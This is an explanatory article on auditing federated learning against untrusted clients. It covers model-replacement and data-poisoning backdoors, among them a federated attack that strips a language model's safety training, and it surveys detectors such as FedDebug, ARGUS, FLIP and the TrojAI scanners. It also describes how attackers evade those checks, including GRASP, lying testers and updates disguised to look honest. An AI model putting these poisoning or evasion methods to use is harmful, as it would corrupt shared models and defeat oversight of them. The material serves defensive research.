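# Auditing federated learning by probing its models, and the limits when clients are untrusted

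## How federated learning works and what an auditor can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without any party handing over its data. Each party trains the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and were thinking of phones, because what people type and photograph is good training data but also private. Google and Apple have since trained keyboard models this way, hospitals have applied the method to medical records, and banks have used it to detect fraud, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues describe in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026).

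The same arrangement makes the participants hard to check. A company that trains a model in its own data centre can search the training data for anything suspicious. In a federation, each client trains on its own data, and no one else sees that data. An auditor is whoever tests for misbehaviour, which could be the server that combines the clients' work, another client or an outside body. The auditor has to judge from the shared model, the changes that clients send, and whatever clients report about themselves.

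### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a typical round into five steps. The server first picks the clients for the round; if they are phones, it picks ones that are idle, plugged in and on wi-fi. Those clients download a training program and the current shared model, called the global model. Each client runs the program on its own data, adjusting the model's parameters in many small steps that reduce the model's errors. It then subtracts the parameters it received from the adjusted ones and sends the server the difference, called its update. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the global model. Training for a phone application typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds.

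The averaging rule is short:

new model = old model + sum over clients of (client's share of the data × client's update)

In symbols, wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ/n) Δₖ, where w is the model's parameters, nₖ is the number of examples client k holds, n is the total held by the round's clients, and Δₖ is the client's update. McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as an average of the clients' finished models, which is equivalent because the shares nₖ/n add up to one. These shares are a weakness because the server relies on each client to report how much data it holds. For that reason, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives every client the same weight in its benchmark of attacks.

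Take ten clients with equal amounts of data, so that each has a weight of 1/10, and follow a single parameter that now stands at 0. Nine clients are honest, and nothing in their data moves it. The tenth is malicious and wants it at 1. It sends an update of 1, and the server computes

0 + (9 × 1/10 × 0) + (1/10 × 1) = 0.1

The attacker gets a tenth of the change it wanted. Misbehaviour requires many parameters to change together, so a tenth of the change may produce none of it. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) saw this when their attacker trained on corrupted data but otherwise followed the rules. Averaging cancelled most of the attacker's contribution, and the rest soon disappeared from the global model.

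But nothing in the formula limits the size of an update. If the malicious client sends 10 instead of 1, the server computes 1/10 × 10 = 1 and applies the attacker's full change in a single round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. The attacker subtracts the current model from the one it wants and divides the difference by its own weight. This depends on the honest updates roughly cancelling out, which they increasingly do as training settles. In one test on small photographs, each update had a weight of one hundredth, so the attacker multiplied its update by 100. It took part in only one round, and the global model immediately did what the attacker wanted on almost all the chosen images, with no loss of accuracy elsewhere.

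*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proves in general that no rule that only takes a weighted sum of updates can withstand even one participant who is free to send arbitrary values. A participant who knows the sum of the others' updates can choose its own to produce any total it wants. A server that can measure updates can counter this by shrinking any that exceeds a set size. With a cap of 1, the attacker in the example is back to 0.1.

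The attacker can then try again. In the second round the parameter starts at 0.1, the attacker sends the missing 0.9, and the parameter moves to 0.19. It reaches about 0.52 after seven rounds and about 0.90 after 22. This works only while the honest clients leave the parameter alone. If their data pull it all the way back to 0 in every round, it never gets past 0.1, so an attacker does best to choose behaviour that the honest clients' data don't affect. Experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained an image classifier to label certain cars as birds, and the mislabelling lasted longer when the cue was a striped wall behind the car than when it was green paint. They guess that green cars are more similar to the honest participants' images, so the honest updates overwrite the mislabelling.

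### Organisations, phones and networks without a server

The type of federation affects how often an attacker can try again. Avent and colleagues use the term cross-silo for a federation of organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically between 2 and 100. The server can address each client by name, almost all clients are always available, and most take part in every round, so an auditor can collect evidence about the same client over time. A single bad client also does the most harm in this type of federation, because its weight is large and it can attack continuously.

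Cross-device federations draw on phones or other consumer devices, potentially billions. The server takes a fresh sample each round, keeps no list of clients by identity and expects 5% or more of the sample to drop out. Each device has little weight (a keyboard model that Daly and colleagues describe used 6,500 devices a round) and may take part only once or a few times. This limits an attacker with a single phone, but not one who controls thousands. It also makes auditing harder, because a suspect device may never return.

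Some networks have no server. Each client, usually called a node, trains its own copy of the model and averages its parameters with those of a few neighbours, and the copies should converge over time. Each node therefore has to do its own auditing. In CHORUS, the method in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a node screens what its neighbours send, averages its own parameters with those it accepts, and keeps a running record of how much it trusts each neighbour. A node may reject what a neighbour sends while that neighbour continues to merge what the node sends.

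### Adapters, uneven data and hidden updates

Large language models are too big to pass back and forth in this way. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, reported that working systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, whereas large language models have billions. Federations that work with language models therefore usually freeze the model and train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. The most common technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. As Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Federated Large Language Models*, LoRA leaves a layer's large matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer's output for an input x changes from Wx to Wx + BAx. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 8, the thin matrices together contain 65,536 numbers,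 compared with 16.8 million in W. Clients send only their adapters, and the server averages them and returns the result. An auditor who obtains one client's adapter can add it to the frozen model and query the combined model directly.

Data are independent and identically distributed, or IID, when every example comes from the same source by the same random process. Clients' data are usually non-IID. Avent and colleagues describe several kinds of difference: pictures of kangaroos come mostly from Australia, people form the letters of the same word differently, two people would finish the same sentence with different words, and some clients have far more data than others. Honest updates therefore point in different directions, and an unusual update is only weak evidence of an attack. *GuardFed* (2025) notes that these natural differences hide malicious behaviour, especially when the attacker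 makes small changes. Attackers can also deliberately make their updates resemble honest ones. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes one attack that keeps each number in its update within the range typical of honest clients, and others that limit the update's distance from the honest ones. The server can't safely discard every unusual update, because the variety of the clients' data is a main reason for using federated learning.

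Secure aggregation further limits what an auditor can see, because it hides individual updates to protect users' privacy. In a common design of next-word model, some parameters change only if the user has typed a particular word, so a single update reveals which words that user typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) introduced a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no single one. Clients mask their updates with random numbers that cancel in the sum. Suppose three clients hold the numbers 3, 5 and 7, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts: 40 for the first and second client, 75 for the first and third, and 12 for the second and third. The first client sends 3 + 40 + 75 = 118, which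 wraps to 18. The second sends 5 − 40 + 12 = −23, which wraps to 77, and the third sends 7 − 75 − 12 = −80, which wraps to 20. Each number looks random to the server, but the three add up to 115, which wraps to 15, the true sum. The full protocol also recovers the sum when up to a third of the clients drop out midway.

A server in that position cannot pick out an anomalous update or trace it to its sender, which is why Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that secure aggregation makes their attack easier. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) makes the broader point that stronger privacy often leaves less for a defence to observe. Even enforcing the cap on update size now needs extra cryptography, because the server cannot measure individual updates. Avent and colleagues point to range proofs, which let a client show that a hidden number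 lies within set limits, though in 2019 researchers were still looking for efficient ones.

### What clients can do wrong

The crudest form of misbehaviour is for a client to send updates that make the model worse at everything. Ordinary accuracy tests reveal this damage, but not which client caused it. A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model malfunctions only when an input contains a particular trigger. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes artificial triggers, such as a white square in the corner of a picture, from semantic triggers, which are natural features such as a car being green. The attacker has good reason to keep the model accurate on other inputs, because nobody would deploy a visibly broken model.

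Both are forms of poisoning, the corruption of the global model, which an attacker can do in two ways. In data poisoning, it corrupts its training data and then trains as instructed. In model poisoning, it manipulates the update itself, as in the scaling trick above. Model poisoning is stronger. In the photograph experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker with 1% of the participants achieved by model replacement what took 20% by data poisoning. The difference matters to an auditor because proof that a client ran the prescribed training program would rule out a manipulated update but not data poisoning.

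A client's fine-tuning can also weaken a language model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. This can happen deliberately or by accident, and it makes the model more likely to comply with such requests from any user, without a trigger.

Other misconduct may leave the model's behaviour looking normal. A client may train on data it has no right to use. *FedAttr* (2026) studies a case where the owner has put a hidden watermark in the documents and the auditor wants to know which clients trained on them. A client may also skip the work and still collect the finished model. Avent and colleagues discuss such free-riding mainly among organisations that are business rivals. A client may also alter the model to spy on others' data. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) deals with poisoning used for membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the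 training data. It proposes a filter that compares the angles between updates.

### Four levels of access

Which of these an auditor can catch depends on what it is allowed to inspect. Detection means establishing that something is wrong, and attribution means identifying the client that caused it. The table shows what is possible in principle, regardless of how well any given method performs.

| What the auditor can examine | Detection | Attribution |
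|---|---|---|
| Global model only | Yes, if the misbehaviour left a trace that survived averaging | No |
| Sums over groups of clients | Yes, with less dilution than in the global model | Yes, by comparing groups with different members |
| Single updates | Yes, if the update differs in a way the auditor can test | Yes, to the account that sent the update |
| Answers from the client itself | Only if the client is truthful or something backs its answers | Yes, on the same condition |

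Every client has the global model, including its parameters, because the server sends it out for training. An outside auditor may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Neither can tell from the model alone which client was responsible for a change. In the ten-client example, the parameter moved to 0.1 because one client sent 1, but the model would have been the same if all ten clients had sent 0.1.

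Sums over groups of clients resolve that ambiguity. If the auditor learns that clients one to five contributed 0 in total and clients six to ten contributed 1, it knows which half to look at, and other groupings can narrow the search further. *FedAttr* assumes a form of secure aggregation in which the server may request the sum over any group above a minimum size. An auditor who saves the global model after every round and knows which clients took part already has similar information, because the change from one model to the next is the average of that round's updates. In a cross-silo federation where every client takes part in every round, though, the group never changes, so the auditor cannot use these averages to tell clients apart.

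Most published defences against backdoors need access to individual clients' updates. Dao and colleagues, for instance, assume a trustworthy server that sees every update in the clear. Methods that look for outliers also need most clients to be honest, as Fenaux and colleagues explain, so at most four of ten clients can be malicious. One attacker can register many accounts, so separate accounts may not belong to separate parties.

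Answers from the client are the least secure kind of evidence. The auditor might send test inputs and ask for the local model's outputs, or ask for its training error, but a dishonest client can keep a clean copy of the model to answer these requests. The answers are credible only with further support, such as attestation, which is hardware-backed evidence that a stated program ran on a machine. Avent and colleagues imagine a phone attesting that an update came from correct training on pictures taken by its own camera.

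### Elicitation and the measures of success

An auditor who has all of a model's parameters may still see nothing wrong, because a backdoored model passes ordinary tests. Audits of behaviour therefore depend on elicitation, which means choosing inputs or intervening lightly in the model so that it shows behaviour that ordinary use would not reveal. Examples include searching for a backdoor's trigger, putting the same forbidden request to a language model in fifty different wordings, and slightly shifting the model's internal signals to see whether its answers change in character.

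The usual measure of a backdoor's strength is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 930 of 1,000 triggered pictures come out as "bird", the rate is 93%. The rate should be compared with a baseline, since even a failed attack can score above zero. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried an older attack that failed completely but still scored 10%, because a tenth of the test pictures were birds.

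An audit's true-positive rate is the share of malicious cases that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags. CHORUS, the method for networks without a server, rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters in its tests. Whether that false-positive rate is good enough depends on how rare attackers are. Suppose an audit with a 4.7% false-positive rate catches 90% of malicious clients, and 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious. It flags 9 of the 10 malicious clients and about 47 of the 990 honest ones, so only about one in six flagged clients is malicious.

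## Finding poisoned classifiers with test inputs and reconstructed triggers

A server that receives each client's update separately can add an update to the global model to get a working copy of that client's model. It can then test the copy on any input without the client's knowledge. Researchers first developed such tests for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as types of traffic sign. Some tests run every client's model on the same inputs and look for one that behaves differently from the rest. Others search a model for a backdoor's trigger.

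### Comparing clients' models on the same inputs

The server usually has no labelled test images, because the data stay with the clients, so it can't measure each model's accuracy and investigate the worst. *FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) showed how to look for a faulty client without test data. In its example, several hospitals jointly train a model on chest X-rays. The developer notices that the model is getting worse and suspects that one hospital has mislabelled its images, but can't ask to see them.

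FedDebug first generates images of random noise in the same format as the real ones and runs all the clients' models on each. It keeps an image if at least five models assign it to the same class and that exact set of models has not already agreed on an earlier image. By default, it stops once it has ten images. FedDebug never checks whether the models' answers are right, so it doesn't matter that the noise images have no known class.

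FedDebug compares the models' neurons, the units whose values a network computes on the way to its answer. A neuron counts as active if its value exceeds 0.003. FedDebug leaves out each client in turn and counts the neurons that are active in all the remaining models. It treats the group that shares the most active neurons as honest and the client left out of that group as the suspect.

Suppose an image activates neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 in client A's model, 1, 2, 3 and 5 in B's, 1, 2, 3 and 6 in C's, and 1, 7 and 8 in D's. The models of A, B and C share three active neurons, while any three models that include D's share only neuron 1, so D is the suspect. To look for more faulty clients, FedDebug removes the suspect and repeats the procedure.

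Gill and colleagues tested this with 10, 30 and 50 clients, one of which had trained entirely on wrong labels. FedDebug identified that client on every test image, and the search took about 2% of a round's training time. With two to seven faulty clients, FedDebug was right 90.3% of the time on average, but only 50% to 80% of the time when 50 clients trained ResNet-50, a common type of network. Milder faults were harder to find. When 40% of the faulty client's labels were wrong, accuracy was about 58% for one type of network and 87.5% for another.

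These figures leave out false positives. FedDebug always flags a client as faulty, because one group has the largest overlap even if every client is honest. So it suits a developer who already knows that something is wrong. The faults tested were wrong labels, which change how a model treats ordinary inputs. A backdoor need not change this, and a noise image is unlikely to contain the backdoor's trigger. The non-IID tests were also mild, because clients had different amounts of data but a random mix of classes.

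A server that has some labelled data can compare more than the models' neurons. *Federated Behavioural Planes* (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) places each client on two maps. The first shows which examples the client's model gets wrong, since two models can be equally accurate and fail on different examples. The second uses counterfactuals, which are the smallest changes to an input that make a model change its answer. For a model that predicts diabetes, a counterfactual might be a slightly lower body weight. If similar changes flip two models' answers, their boundaries between the classes are probably in similar places.

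The server turns the maps into weights for the averaging step. A client's error score is 1 minus its distance from the ideal point at the centre of the first map, with a minimum of 0. Its counterfactual score is 1 divided by the average distance between its counterfactuals and those of the other clients. The server multiplies the two scores and rescales the products so they add up to one. If two clients are both 0.2 from the centre and have average counterfactual distances of 1 and 4, their products are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2, so the first gets four times the weight. A moving average over rounds protects honest clients that occasionally deviate.

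Fenoglio and colleagues report that these weights protected the global model better than four established aggregation rules, including the median. They tested them on tabular medical data and small images, with non-IID data and attacks such as flipping every label. However, clients have to train a counterfactual generator alongside the classifier, and the server's own data have to resemble theirs. The error map also gives little protection against a backdoor that causes no errors on ordinary examples.

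### Secret probes

An attacker who knows the test can prepare for it, so Pan and Tang (2026) keep the test inputs secret in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*. Their method is for networks without a server, where some nodes test the models their neighbours send. Each test has three parts.

In the first part, the auditing node feeds the model meaningless inputs and checks how evenly it spreads its probability over the classes. An honest model should have no strong opinion about noise. A backdoor pulls the model towards the attacker's chosen class, and Pan and Tang expect some inputs that merely come near the trigger to set it off. Their score is

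highest class probability × (1 − normalised entropy)

Normalised entropy measures how even the probabilities are, from 0 when one class has all the probability to 1 when all classes are equally likely. With five classes, an unpoisoned model that gives each a probability of 0.2 scores 0.2 × (1 − 1) = 0. A model that gives one class 0.9 and the others 0.025 each has a normalised entropy of about 0.29, so it scores 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.64. The node uses the highest score over all its probes.

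The second part of the test is meant to catch an attacker who trains its model to give no class a high probability on any noise input. Such a model must still give one class a very high probability on triggered inputs, which Pan and Tang argue requires an abrupt boundary around the normal data. The node therefore adds small random disturbances to the model's internal signals and measures how much the class probabilities change.

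The third part looks for a few neurons with extreme values. A stealthy trigger leaves only a faint trace inside the network, so the attacker needs large weights to turn that trace into a different answer. Halving the strength of the trace doubles the weights needed. These weights also produce unusually large values on clean inputs, which the node can measure with a statistic called kurtosis.

For each part, the node calculates how far a neighbour's score is from the median of the neighbours it tested, in units of the median deviation. It adds up the three results and converts the sum into a reward that falls towards zero as the sum grows. The neighbour's trust score is a running average of these rewards, and the node excludes any neighbour below a threshold from the next round of averaging. Because the unit is the median deviation, half the neighbours deviate by at least one unit on any one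 part, whether or not anyone is malicious. An honest node can therefore lose trust, but auditors keep retesting neglected neighbours, so a low score need not be permanent.

Pan and Tang simulated 20 nodes, only four of which ran audits. When the other nodes averaged parameters, they gave 50% of the weight to their own, 45% to those of auditing neighbours and 5% to those of other neighbours. The simulations used two networks, one with a few highly connected hubs and one where every node had the same number of neighbours. With 30% of the nodes malicious and no defence, a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier had an attack success rate of 60% in the hub network and 73% in the even network. Auditing reduced these rates to 4% and 5%, with accuracy at about 85%. For a language model that sorted sentences from medical abstracts into five types, auditing reduced the rates from 59% to 10% in the hub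 network and from 75% to 19% in the even network. FLAME, an older defence that clusters updates, reduced the language model's rate in the even network further, to 7%, but accuracy was 62%, compared with 69% under auditing.

The auditors' position mattered a great deal. When Pan and Tang assigned the same audits to randomly chosen nodes, the attack success rates for text were 29% and 27%. Even the good results come from only three runs each and vary considerably between them.

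Pan and Tang's experiments don't establish their claim that the secrecy of the probes makes targeted evasion practically impossible. The attackers disguised the size and direction of their updates, which defeats defences based on distances and angles, but they did not train their models to pass the three tests. Some of the probes are also easy to guess. The image probes were a checkerboard, random noise and a uniform shift of the colour channels, and an attacker who had read the paper could practise on two of the three. The comparison with the median also requires most tested neighbours to be honest, and the simulations kept malicious nodes below half of every auditor's neighbours.

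### When the clients do the testing

Clients' own data are often better for testing than random noise. If a model labels green cars as birds, a client with photographs of green cars may notice, while a server without any cannot. BaFFLe (Andreina and colleagues, 2021) and CrowdGuard (Rieger and colleagues, 2024) both rely partly on clients who check a model on their own data and vote on it, according to *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026). In BaFFLe, a server coordinates a quorum, or required number of votes, while CrowdGuard sends the model to a random subset of clients. FLShield also has participants validate models on their own data.

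Gill and colleagues object that testing burdens small devices, that sending one client's model to another can leak private data, and that the server has to rely on what clients report. The last objection is the most serious for an audit, because the attacker may be one of the testers. A malicious tester can shield an accomplice by reporting that nothing is wrong, or frame an honest client by reporting a backdoor that isn't there.

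The number of votes needed for rejection determines whether lying testers can more easily frame an honest client or hide a backdoor. Suppose five testers examine each model, two of them lie, and each honest tester independently notices a real backdoor 80% of the time. If rejection takes two votes, the three honest testers catch the backdoor about 90% of the time, but the two liars can expel anyone they like. If it takes three votes, the liars can't expel anyone by themselves, but all three honest testers have to notice the backdoor, which happens only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The liars can also still expel an honest client if an honest tester makes a mistake. If each honest tester raises a false alarm 10% of the time, there is a 27% chance that at least one of them supplies the third vote.

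Voting therefore works only if liars are a known minority of the testers, and an attacker with many accounts can violate this condition. Even if every tester is honest, they will miss a backdoor if its trigger doesn't appear in any of their data.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Testers don't need triggered data if they can work out the trigger from the model itself. Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) does this by searching for the smallest change that sends many different inputs to the same class. Getting a clean model to classify every kind of picture as "bird" should take a large change, but a small patch in the corner may be enough for a backdoored model, because the attacker trained it to respond to that patch.

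The search looks for two things: a pattern δ, which is the picture to paste in, and a mask m, which says how strongly to paste it at each pixel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it completely. As Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, write it, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

and the search minimises

L(M(x′), t) + α · ‖m‖

M(x′) is the model's output for the altered image, and t is the target class. L measures how far the output is from t, so it is small when the model classifies the altered images as t. ‖m‖ is the sum of all the mask values and measures the size of the change. The number α sets how much weight that size gets in the total. The search starts with some mask and pattern and adjusts both in small steps, calculating each time which adjustment would reduce the total most, much as training adjusts a model's parameters.

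In a simple example, images have four pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and all the test images are black. A clean model classifies an image as "bird" when its pixels add up to more than 2. To get a black image classified as "bird", the search has to paste in white with mask values that add up to just over 2. If an attacker has made the fourth pixel count four times as much, a mask value of 0.5 on that pixel gives it a value of (1 − 0.5) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which counts as 2 and reaches the threshold. The search therefore needs a mask total of just over 0.5, compared with just over 2 for the clean model.

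An auditor rarely has a clean copy of the model, so Neural Cleanse compares the classes within one model. It repeats the search with each class as the target and looks for a class that needs an exceptionally small mask. If nine classes need masks of size 60 to 90 and the tenth needs a mask of only 9, the tenth is probably the attacker's target. The search also returns the mask and pattern, which show roughly what the trigger looks like and where it is.

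### Early use in federated learning

Zhang and colleagues brought this search into federated learning to repair the global model. In FLIP, each honest client reconstructs triggers from the global model, pastes them onto its own images, and trains on those images with their correct labels. A picture of a cat with the reconstructed patch is still labelled "cat", so the honest updates train the model to ignore the patch. After training, FLIP also rejects inputs on which the model has low confidence. Since nobody has to inspect individual updates, FLIP should be compatible with secure aggregation, though it can't identify who planted the backdoor.

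The tests used three collections of small images, with four attackers among the ten clients in each round. When each attacker took part only once, simpler defences did about as well as FLIP. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, trimming extreme values left an attack success rate of 6%, compared with 8% for FLIP. But when attackers took part in every round, trimming left a rate of 92%, while FLIP reduced it from 85% to 23%. On handwritten digits, FLIP reduced the rate from 100% to 2%.

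These gains came with a drop in accuracy, from 78% to 71% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues also proved that the defence must help if the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one. The proof assumes a single-layer model, one honest client and one attacker, and both the proof and the tests cover only triggers that are fixed patches.

### ARGUS and the comparison of triggers

Trigger reconstruction can raise false alarms when clients' data differ. A node whose photographs are mostly of cats will send a model that leans towards "cat", and a neighbour may easily find a small change that makes the model classify other pictures as cats. Biswas and colleagues designed ARGUS to distinguish these false alarms from real backdoors in networks without a server. They reasoned that two neighbours who examine the same backdoored model should find similar triggers, because both are reconstructing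 the one the attacker planted. If there is no backdoor, each neighbour's result depends on its own data, so the two results should look like unrelated noise.

In each round, a node tests every model its neighbours send, using at most one of its own images per class. It calculates which pixels would most easily change the model's prediction from one class to another, takes these as a first guess at the trigger, and refines the guess in small steps. If the refined trigger makes the model assign enough images to the target class, the node flags the model. The threshold can be low because a flag only starts the next stage.

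The node then contacts the sender's other neighbours, who have received the same model. Each neighbour either sends back the trigger it reconstructed or reports that it found nothing suspicious. The node keeps only the strongest pixels of each trigger, 51 out of 1,024 for CIFAR-10, and uses a standard measure of image similarity to compare their arrangement. It rejects the model if enough neighbours found a trigger similar to its own.

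ARGUS sets the similarity threshold before training, without access to any actual trigger. It simulates 10,000 pairs of random triggers, measures how similar they are by chance, and places the threshold near the top of that range. For CIFAR-10, the threshold was about 0.42. Each node also keeps a record of its neighbours. After rejecting a neighbour several times in a row, the node treats it as a suspect and ignores its models. If more rejections soon follow, the node excludes that neighbour permanently.

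Most tests used 16 nodes with three neighbours each. Two of the nodes were attackers that planted the same trigger, a small square in the bottom right corner. The table gives attack success rates, together with the accuracy of ARGUS and of an ideal defence that knows which nodes are attackers. Multi-Krum is an older rule that discards the updates farthest from the rest.

| Data | No defence | Multi-Krum | ARGUS | Accuracy: ARGUS / ideal |
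|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, very uneven across nodes | 78.0% | 17.8% | 6.9% | 45.6% / 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10, moderately uneven | 72.4% | 15.1% | 1.7% | 53.3% / 54.7% |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 72.8% / 73.5% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 46.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.3% / 48.2% |

Multi-Krum's zeros are probably partly due to the attackers ignoring what their neighbours sent. They did this to keep the backdoor from fading, but it made their models drift away from the others and become easy to spot by distance. ARGUS was clearly better at stopping the backdoor on CIFAR-10, where honest models also differ a lot.

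Most of the benefit came from comparing triggers. When Biswas and colleagues had nodes reject every model they flagged, without contacting anyone, the backdoor almost disappeared. But on the most uneven data the nodes rejected 82% of all models, and accuracy was 13 percentage points below the ideal defence. When they compared triggers, they rejected 14%, about as many as the ideal defence.

On CIFAR-10, a node wrongly rejected an honest model 1.1% of the time and accepted a malicious one 20% of the time. The record of past rejections compensates for many of these wrong acceptances, because the same neighbours test an attacker's models in every round. Biswas and colleagues calculate that after 50 rounds, the chance that a node has permanently excluded a given honest neighbour is at most 0.02%, and the chance that it has failed to exclude a given attacker is below 0.01%. Their calculation assumes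 that each node's error rates stay constant, which may not hold if an attacker changes its behaviour.

Testers can also lie in ARGUS. To frame an honest node, a liar has to supply a trigger that resembles the one another node found, which is harder than casting a vote. Shielding an attacker is as easy as before, because the liar only has to deny finding a trigger. Biswas and colleagues therefore require every node to have more honest neighbours than the number of confirmations needed for rejection, and they set that number above the expected number of attackers among the neighbours. This limits the choice of threshold in a sparse network, because with three neighbours per node, only two others can confirm what a node has found. The attackers in the experiments tried both kinds of lie, but they framed honest nodes with random triggers. Attackers who could predict what an honest node would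 find might do better.

ARGUS looks for small patches, so it cannot detect semantic triggers such as green cars. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave it as an open problem.

### Evidence from the TrojAI programme

The largest body of evidence on trigger reconstruction comes from TrojAI, a research programme outside federated learning. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started it in 2020 to develop ways of finding backdoors in finished models. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models that the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls reconstruction arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. The main alternative, looking for statistical oddities in the parameters, was faster and worked well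 on small models, but the oddities became too faint in large ones.

Several detectors worked on triggers more complicated than a patch in a corner. FeatureRE, which searches the network's internal signals as well as its inputs, reached 93% accuracy on attacks that included changes of image style. For a backdoor that required one trigger in a picture and another in the accompanying question, TIJO raised the area under the curve from 0.6 to 0.92. This measure is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Both examples suggest that trigger reconstruction need not be restricted to patches, as it is in FLIP and ARGUS. But teams had to do substantial work to adapt methods to each new kind of model.

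Computing time was a recurring difficulty. Models that locate objects in a picture consider many boxes at once, which multiplies the number of possible triggers. Older scanners took an average of 50 hours for one such model, when the contest allowed ten minutes. A detector called ODSCAN reduced this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising boxes and classes. That is fast enough to check a model once before using it, but a server that scanned ten clients' models in each of 500 rounds would need 5,000 scans. At 300 seconds each, they would take more than 17 days on one machine. ARGUS keeps its scans small and spreads them over the nodes, but Pan and Tang still considered it too demanding for every node to audit.

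Attackers can also make the trigger search fail. The search relies on gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input affects the model's answer. One of the TrojAI teams developed GRASP, a way of training a backdoor so that the gradients near the trigger no longer lead the search to it. Backdoors trained this way bypassed gradient-based detection and still worked. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for large language models because there are too many possible texts to search.

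Clean models have triggers too, which is the most awkward finding for a federation. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and a scanner can then find a small change that makes the model label an image "cow", although nobody planted that trigger. These natural triggers caused many false positives in the contest. Ex-Ray reduces these false positives by identifying which internal signals normally distinguish two classes. If a reconstructed trigger works mainly through the same signals, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the overall accuracy of one scanner by 17% to 41%.

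ARGUS has no such check. It relies on false alarms looking different to different nodes, which they mostly did in its tests. But a natural trigger that all the honest nodes have learned from similar data would look much the same to all of them. Neighbours examining an honest model could then agree on the trigger and wrongly reject the model.

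## Questioning the shared language model

A classifier has a fixed list of classes, so an auditor can search for a trigger one class at a time. A language model accepts almost any text and can write almost anything in reply, so the auditor has to choose which prompts to try. An auditor with a copy of the global model can try as many as it likes. If the federation trains adapters, the auditor can also remove the adapter to recover the model as it was before training.

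### Putting harmful requests to the model

The simplest probe is a list of harmful requests, such as asking how to build a bomb. The auditor sends each request to the global model and counts the safe answers. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used this probe to measure an attack on a simulated federation. Ten clients trained Llama2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, to follow instructions. Seven honest clients used ordinary conversations from a public collection, either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The other three clients were malicious and used harmful requests followed by full answers.

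The attackers ran the prescribed training program, so this was data poisoning. Their examples were easy to obtain, since they either took them from BeaverTails, a public collection made for safety research, or had another language model write them. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the global model answered safely, as judged by a second language model.

| Honest data | Attackers' data | No attack | Attack | Attack with best of six filters | Attack, then retraining |
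|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 66.2% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 84.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 66.2% | 11.4% | 16.7% | 83.1% |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 43.3% | 12.3% | 14.0% | 82.1% |
| WildChat | Generated | 43.3% | 5.8% | 10.2% | 72.5% |

The model stayed about as useful as before. In the first row's setting, its score on a general helpfulness test fell only from 4.19 to 4.14, so ordinary users would have noticed little.

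The six filters are rules for combining updates that should withstand malicious clients. The median and the trimmed mean take middle values for each parameter, while Krum, DnC, FoolsGold and Residual drop suspicious updates or give them less weight. None of them raised the safety rate by more than 5.4 percentage points. Ye and colleagues think this is because honest and malicious clients teach the model similar things. An honest client's detailed instructions for making a sandwich and a malicious client's detailed instructions for making a bomb both train it to answer fully without refusing. In a separate run with four malicious clients out of ten, the malicious updates didn't stand out as a group, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients.

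The way the server picked clients may also have made the filters less effective. It used three of the ten clients in each round. If it picked them at random, attackers were in the majority in about 18% of rounds, and a filter that follows the majority can't help in those rounds.

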